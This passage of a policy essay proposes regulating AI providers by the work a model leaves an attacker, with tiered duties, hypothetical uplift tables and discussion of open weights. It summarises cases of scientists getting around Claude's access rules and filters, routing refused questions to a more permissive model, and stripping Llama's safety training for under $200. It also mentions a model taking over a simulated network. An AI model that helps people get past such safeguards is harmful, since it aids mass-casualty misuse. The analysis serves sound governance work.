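These laws have different purposes, and only the gun rule depends directly on how much work a product leaves the buyer. The other cases help explain why that is a better test than how much the seller supplied. The aircraft rule counts shares of the work, and paid help can make the shares on paper misleading. The FCC's amplifier rule stopped sellers from using a missing part as an excuse, and Vine-Glo's staff did the work that the product left undone.

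A remaining-work test for AI would measure what a particular kind of user still has to do after the model has helped, and how likely that user is to succeed. Suppose a task has ten steps. Anyone can do each of the first nine in a day, but the tenth is a practical skill that takes a beginner two years to learn, and only one beginner in a hundred succeeds.

One model does the nine easy steps of a ten-step task. It completes 90% of the steps but saves the beginner only nine days out of more than two years, and the beginner's chance of finishing is still 1%. A second model only makes the tenth step easy enough for anyone to do in a day, which is 10% of the task, but the beginner can now finish in ten days and is certain to succeed. A law based on the share of the task each model completes would put the heavier duties on the first model, even though the second helps the beginner far more.

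The first model isn't harmless for everyone, though. The table applies some of ATF's factors to what it leaves two different users to do.

| Factor | Beginner | Trained technician |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About two years | One day |
| Expertise | Must learn a rare skill | Already has it |
| Equipment | Must find a workshop | Has one at work |
| Risk of ruining the attempt | High | Low |

The technician could have finished in ten days without the model and needs one day with it. The model doesn't make the technician more likely to succeed on a given attempt, but it allows up to ten times as many attempts in the same time. By ATF's standard, the remaining work is quick and easy for the technician but neither quick nor easy for the beginner, so a regulator would have to specify which users the test covers.

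Regulators should also check whether someone else sells the missing step. If the beginner can pay a laboratory to do the tenth step without being questioned about it, they don't need two years of practice. ATF accounts for this with its factor on the availability of parts, and the FAA does so with its column for paid help. In that situation, making the laboratory check its customers may be more effective than restricting the model.

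The test still needs a baseline, because the amount of work left shows how close the user is to finishing but not how much of that progress is uplift from the model. A model that leaves an hour's work seems dangerous by ATF's standard, but it adds very little if a free program already leaves only 70 minutes.

In the gun ruling, the kit also had to be a "weapon" before the Court considered how easy it was to finish. The kit's name made its purpose as a weapon obvious, but most AI models have no such obvious purpose. ATF's rule similarly excludes raw material that nobody could identify as part of a gun. A general-purpose model is more like a well-equipped workshop, which people can use to make a gun or a garden gate. *VanDerStok* is therefore a useful guide to measuring completeness, but it gives little support for treating such a model as an unfinished weapon.

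### The same box for every buyer

A kit's contents are fixed, so ATF could buy one and time a tester working on the same parts that every other customer would receive. A seller who asks ATF for a ruling must submit a sample with any tools, instructions and marketing material that buyers will get, and the ruling applies only to that version.

How much an AI model helps depends on who is using it. In Active Site's laboratory trial, people had the same chatbots, but many ended up with the wrong materials, while others got advice that worked. An expert might have noticed the mistake and asked again. How much a model helps also depends on its safeguards and the tools a user connects to it, so a ruling on one version might be a poor guide to another.

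A chatbot's refusal can work like a missing part in a kit, since it leaves the user to find the answer elsewhere. Unlike the kit's buyer, the user can sometimes get what is missing by rewording the request, so much less work may be left after fifty attempts than after one refusal.

A model can also keep reducing the remaining work after the user has started, by helping to correct mistakes, which makes it more like Vine-Glo's visiting staff than the keg. Testers who looked only at the model's first answer would overestimate how much work the user still had to do. Testers would need to let people with different levels of skill keep asking the model for help until they finished or gave up.

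## How much completion should change a provider's duties

Testing the same model with novices, graduates and specialists will produce a different result for each group, and a law has to turn those results into duties for the provider. The scale below is one way to do that. It combines the evidence and rules described so far, but it is not existing law, and its cut-offs are illustrative.

| Typical help | Evidence, with safeguards off | Provider's duty |
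|---|---|---|
| General information | People do about as well with a search engine | None, because the model is a neutral tool |
| Tailored troubleshooting | People get further or finish sooner, but their success rate less than doubles | Monitor use and report serious incidents |
| Design of a hard step | Some group's success rate at least doubles, but most of its attempts still fail | Strong safeguards |
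| Execution of much of the task | A trained group's success rate at least doubles, and most of its attempts succeed | Identity checks and vetted access |
| Execution with little human work left | Most novices' attempts succeed, or the model completes the task alone | No release |

"Success rate" here means successful attempts per year of work, so it rises if people fail less often or work faster. The scale covers only tasks that could kill many people or cause comparable damage. Testers would compare each model with the tools available in a fixed year before capable AI existed, so that successive small gains add up.

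The level depends on the evidence, so the left-hand column is only a guide. A chatbot that only answers questions would belong in the fourth row if its advice on the hardest step let most trained people finish. Duties accumulate from row to row, and the group with the highest result sets the level. A regulator would place each ability separately, so the same model could be in the last row for hacking and the second for biology.

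A provider could still release a model with an ability in the last row if tests showed that its safeguards kept that ability from users. In the fourth row, vetted customers could have the full ability while everyone else got a restricted version. At every level, a provider that learned a customer was making a weapon would have to act.

Toh and Jain (2026) also propose a graded scheme, in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, with tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work. A system's capability, autonomy, field of use and declared purpose may each indicate a different tier, and the system goes into the highest. Public bodies would run the scheme. Its tiers determine who may use a model, whereas the scale above determines what the model's provider must do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a company scale from G42, an AI firm in Abu Dhabi, with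 four security levels. The first requires no new measures and applies to models with minimal hazardous abilities. The third applies to models approaching abilities that could help state programmes.

### One model and three kinds of user

Suppose a model helps with a dangerous task that takes about a year to attempt. The table gives the chance that one attempt succeeds.

| User | Without AI | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
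|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 6% | 1.2% |
| Graduate in a related field | 10% | 55% | 14% |
| Specialist | 60% | 75% | 66% |

With safeguards off, novices succeed six times as often but still usually fail, so the provider should put strong safeguards in place. Graduates succeed more than five times as often, and most of their attempts work, so the provider should limit access to vetted users.

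The specialists' chance of success rises by only a quarter, which on its own would suggest monitoring. Suppose the model also cuts the time they need for an attempt from twelve months to four. A specialist can then make three attempts a year and average 2.25 successes instead of 0.6, nearly four times as many. That increase puts the specialists in the vetted-access row as well, but a trial that recorded only whether people finished would not detect it.

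With safeguards on, novices succeed 1.2 times as often as without AI, and graduates 1.4 times as often. If a specialist's attempt now takes ten months, the specialist succeeds about 1.3 times as often per year. All three results fall in the monitoring row. The provider could therefore offer the safeguarded version to the public, keep checking that the safeguards work, and reserve the unrestricted version for vetted customers.

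The safeguards-on figures are the hardest to measure. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) suggest a method in which the developer estimates the risk without the model and then with an unrestricted version. The developer then pays testers to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long they take. It adds that time to the time an attacker would need, and estimates how many attackers would give up. By this measure, imperfect safeguards can still work. If an attacker needs three weeks to get round them and the model then saves two weeks of work, the attacker has gained nothing.

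However, Clymer and colleagues consider only novices with less than $30,000 to spend and assume that the model adds no risk in any other way. In the hypothetical case, that assumption would leave out both groups that put the model in the vetted-access row.

### Novices, experts and the people in between

Company thresholds and safeguards have often focused on novices, and the usual reason is that novices far outnumber specialists. Very few people want to cause mass deaths, but a tiny fraction of a whole population is still far more people than the same fraction of a few hundred thousand specialists. If a model let ordinary people do what only specialists can do now, the number of capable attackers could rise enormously.

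The opposing argument is that a model will give dangerous help to experts before it can do the same for novices. An expert knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, whereas Hong and colleagues warn that a novice may be unable to do either. On this view, a government that waited for novices to succeed in a trial might act only after trained people had been getting dangerous help for years.

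Two past attacks give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, included trained scientists. The FBI concluded that a senior US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Neither case involved AI, and two cases are not enough to predict who will attack next. But they show that people with scientific training sometimes want to do this kind of harm.

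Experts may have less to gain, though, because they can already do much of the work. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect state programmes to gain less than others in relative terms, but say even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a programme already has specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories. AI can also help experts and non-experts do different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, distinguishes non-experts making existing weapons from experts making new ones.

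People whose expertise falls between that of novices and specialists may matter most in the near future. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with university-level training in biology could benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field could use a model to fill the gaps in their knowledge. Both groups have more to gain than specialists and can use the help better than novices. They also far outnumber specialists.

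Which group adds the most harm depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. Suppose 100 novices, ten graduates and one specialist work on the hypothetical task every year. Without safeguards, the model would add five successes a year by novices, 4.5 by graduates and 1.65 by the specialist. If every success did equal harm, novices would account for the largest share of the added harm. If a specialist's success did ten times as much harm as anyone else's, the specialist would account for more of it than the other 110 people combined.

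Nobody knows these numbers well enough to pick one group to protect against. But the two arguments are compatible, because one is about which group gains first and the other is about which group is largest. So testers should report results for each group, as Chan and colleagues recommend, and a provider should take on the duties attached to a level as soon as any group reaches it. For most dangerous tasks, trained people will probably get there first.

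The choice of group also affects which safeguards make sense. A novice may have to ask basic questions about a known weapon, which a provider can train a filter to recognise. An expert's questions may look just like ordinary research, so the provider also needs to know who is asking.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides evidence that trained people seek this kind of help. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude, the company's model, for research that could have supported biological weapons. In all five, people got around the rules that limit where Claude is available.

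| Research | Claude's part | Effect of the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A request to help write a grant application, and later some editing | Blocked the original requests |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weeks of help with planning and data analysis | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Drafted a full grant application in about an hour | None |
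| Animal venoms, with the stated aim of new medicines | Helped build a catalogue and a design system | Very little |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Helped with the research and progress reports | Very little |

The filters let most of the toxin work through by design. Anthropic had built them to stop novices from recreating known weapons, whereas these users were trained researchers working on new compounds. The company concludes that filters alone cannot separate helpful from harmful research at this level, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

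Anthropic does not say that any of the scientists intended harm, and the published evidence doesn't establish that they were state-sponsored weapons developers. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before publication, does describe them that way in Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times story. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, points out in Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) that the diseases involved are current health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Armies also fund such research to protect their troops.

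The cases are better evidence of demand than of uplift, because nobody compared the scientists' progress with what they would have achieved without Claude. In the bird flu case, Anthropic thought the help was mostly clerical. The company also chose these five as notable examples. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

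The chikungunya case shows the limits of one company's precautions. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, the operator returned within days. The platform also sent a competitor's more permissive model the questions that Claude would refuse. If only one provider vets its customers, some of them will go elsewhere. That is a good reason to apply the duty to vet to every provider whose models have the same capability.

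At the time, the United States had no such duty. According to Gounder, the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University praised Anthropic's work but stressed that it was voluntary. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the computer scientist John Thickstun calls it uncomfortable that companies must make such judgements for society without democratic oversight. Companies would still have to make difficult judgements under a legal scale, but the public could argue about them first.

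### Regulating uses or companies instead

Many critics would rather regulate what people do with AI. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) argues that policymakers treat AI as a single thing and then turn to controls on whole systems. He thinks the risk comes from particular capabilities and the conditions under which people can access them. He would set clear rules against specific kinds of misuse and consider identity checks for the most sensitive capabilities.

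Much of this agrees with the scale, which places abilities separately and also relies on identity checks. The disagreement is about how much rules on users can achieve. Such rules work well when a business uses AI openly, for example to choose whom to hire. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that model providers often can't see the harm their models do in a particular setting, while the businesses deploying them are closer to it. But someone secretly making a weapon is already breaking the law, and there may be no business between that person and the model. Punishment after an attack would come too late for the victims, so the provider is often the only party that can intervene in time.

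Rules on uses can also burden more people than rules on providers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of a Texas bill on AI in important decisions. They think the bill could have required a small business to write an impact assessment because a social media algorithm had chosen who saw its job advertisement.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that develop the most advanced AI. A company might be covered if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that if dangerous abilities triggered legal duties, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities. They also point to dangers that tests of a single model would miss. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, or combine two models that are much more dangerous together than apart.

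These are strong reasons to use spending to decide who must test and secure their work, but weaker reasons to give every large developer the same duties regardless of what the tests find. To keep developers from benefiting by not testing, the law could place any untested ability one level higher until the developer supplied evidence. Toh and Jain propose a similar provisional rule.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach could miss dangerous models that are behind the frontier, and say they don't have a very good answer. The gap is especially large for specialised biology software, which a university laboratory could build for far less than $1 billion. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. A law would need a separate trigger for such tools, based on what they can do.

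### Setting the levels by risk

The scale would also require strong safeguards for a model that doubled the chance of success from one in a million to two in a million, even though almost nobody would succeed. A limit based on risk would avoid this flaw.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries set such limits. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk unacceptable if a member of the public faces a yearly chance of death from it above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million. Industries that use two limits like these usually require operators to keep reducing a risk that falls between them until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An explicit limit applies to the harm itself and lets a government treat biological and cyber risks consistently.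 It also stops a company from deciding what is acceptable after seeing its own results.

Estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a strict risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds.

Suppose a government will accept one extra attack every thousand years from a given model. It estimates that ten people a year will attempt an attack, and that 1% of those who complete the task in a trial could also do everything the trial left out. The expected number of extra attacks per year is then 10 × 0.01 × the increase in the chance of success. This stays at or below 0.001 if the model adds no more than one percentage point. The scale could therefore require strong safeguards only if a model doubles the success rate and adds at least one point.

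The limit falls to a tenth of a point if 100 people a year try instead of ten, and rises to ten points if only one tries. The number of attempts is very hard to estimate because it depends on motives and organisation as well as knowledge. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes, for example, that terrorist groups with close ties to local people may avoid catastrophic attacks that would cost them support. A risk estimate this uncertain can show that a threshold is badly placed, but it can't replace tests of what people do with a model.

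### Defenders and scientists

Restricting a dangerous ability also takes it away from people who would use it well. Stout argues that society will need AI systems to detect and respond to misuse, and that these systems must spread widely. Concentrating control in a few approved organisations could slow that spread.

The best objection to the scale's last row comes from cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a realistic simulated network without human help, so it probably belongs in that row when its safeguards are off. A strict ban would keep its hacking abilities from vetted defenders who use them to find flaws. The scale should therefore allow an exception when defenders can use an ability to remove the danger faster than attackers can exploit it. The provider would keep the model on its own servers, vet the defenders and monitor what they did. It could widen access as the fixes spread.

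The exception is much harder to justify in biology. A software company can sometimes release a fix within days, but a new vaccine takes months or longer to develop and produce. Researchers need help with vaccines and medicines, but most of that work doesn't require a model that can carry out a whole dangerous task. Researchers could get the abilities in the fourth row through vetted access.

Vetting may also shut out legitimate scientists because of where they work. Weber would deny these models to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea because, he says, those countries are still developing biological weapons. But an anonymous expert told Gounder that Anthropic's cases could also involve legitimate scientists who wanted the same help as their American and European colleagues.

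### Gaming and late evidence

Any sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this complaint about limits on computing power, where a developer can argue about which computations count.

Several levels of duties reduce the reward for keeping a model's score just below a line, because crossing each line adds one duty instead of all of them at once. Secret test questions also make the test harder to game. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that a US executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The results would determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Secrecy makes it harder to train a model for the test, but it also makes flaws in the test harder for outsiders to notice, so independent experts with clearance should review it.

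Someone also has to check the developer's results. Stout warns that private verifiers would depend on fees from the companies they assess, as credit-rating agencies did. A regulator could reduce this dependence by choosing the verifier and paying it from a levy on all covered developers.

A more serious problem is that evidence may arrive too late, because a provider's duties have to be set before a large trial with human participants could finish. Before release, developers would use automated tests and small expert exercises to give each ability a provisional level, choosing the higher level when the results were unclear. Later trials could raise or lower that level.

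This works for a model on the provider's own servers because the provider can correct a mistake. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer keeps looking for new ways around its safeguards after release. It forecasts the risk a month ahead and, if necessary, restricts access before the risk passes the limit.

### Why duties on open weights must come before release

According to Toh and Jain, a provider that runs a model on its own servers can monitor use, limit it, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these options, because none of them works on a copy that someone has already downloaded.

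Safeguards inside the weights don't solve the problem, because removing them is cheap. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. CTC Sentinel reports that almost no guardrails remained in a pilot test of open-weight models that others had modified to remove refusals. A safety test of the original model is therefore a poor guide to the safety of the versions people will use.

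Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a better precaution, but further training may undo it too. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans. Researchers later trained it further on 110 such viruses, and Chan and colleagues report that it gained a modest ability to identify virus variants that evade immunity.

For open weights, then, the provider's duties have to depend on the safeguards-off result. Regulators should also require developers to test a version that experts have retrained for the dangerous task, since an attacker could retrain the model too. A model in the first row could be released freely. For a model in the second row, the developer can't monitor users, but it could publish its test results and report any misuse it learned about. From the third row on, the provider has to maintain safeguards, which it can't do for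 copies on other people's computers. The hypothetical model above would be suitable for public use on the provider's servers, but its weights should stay private.

This sets a stricter limit for open models than for hosted ones, which has drawbacks. Open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages and study how it works without depending on a few large companies. In 2024, a US government review concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them, according to Toh and Jain. That review predates the models that can now take over simulated company networks. Most open models would still be unaffected, because the limit applies only to abilities that could contribute to catastrophic harm.

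Wrongly withholding a model's weights is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing them. If a regulator holds back weights that turn out to be harmless, the developer can publish them a year later, and users lose a year of benefits. But nobody can recall weights that turn out to be dangerous after release. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) counts the release of catastrophically dangerous models among the events that could leave governments unable to restrain AI later, and warns that governments may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it.
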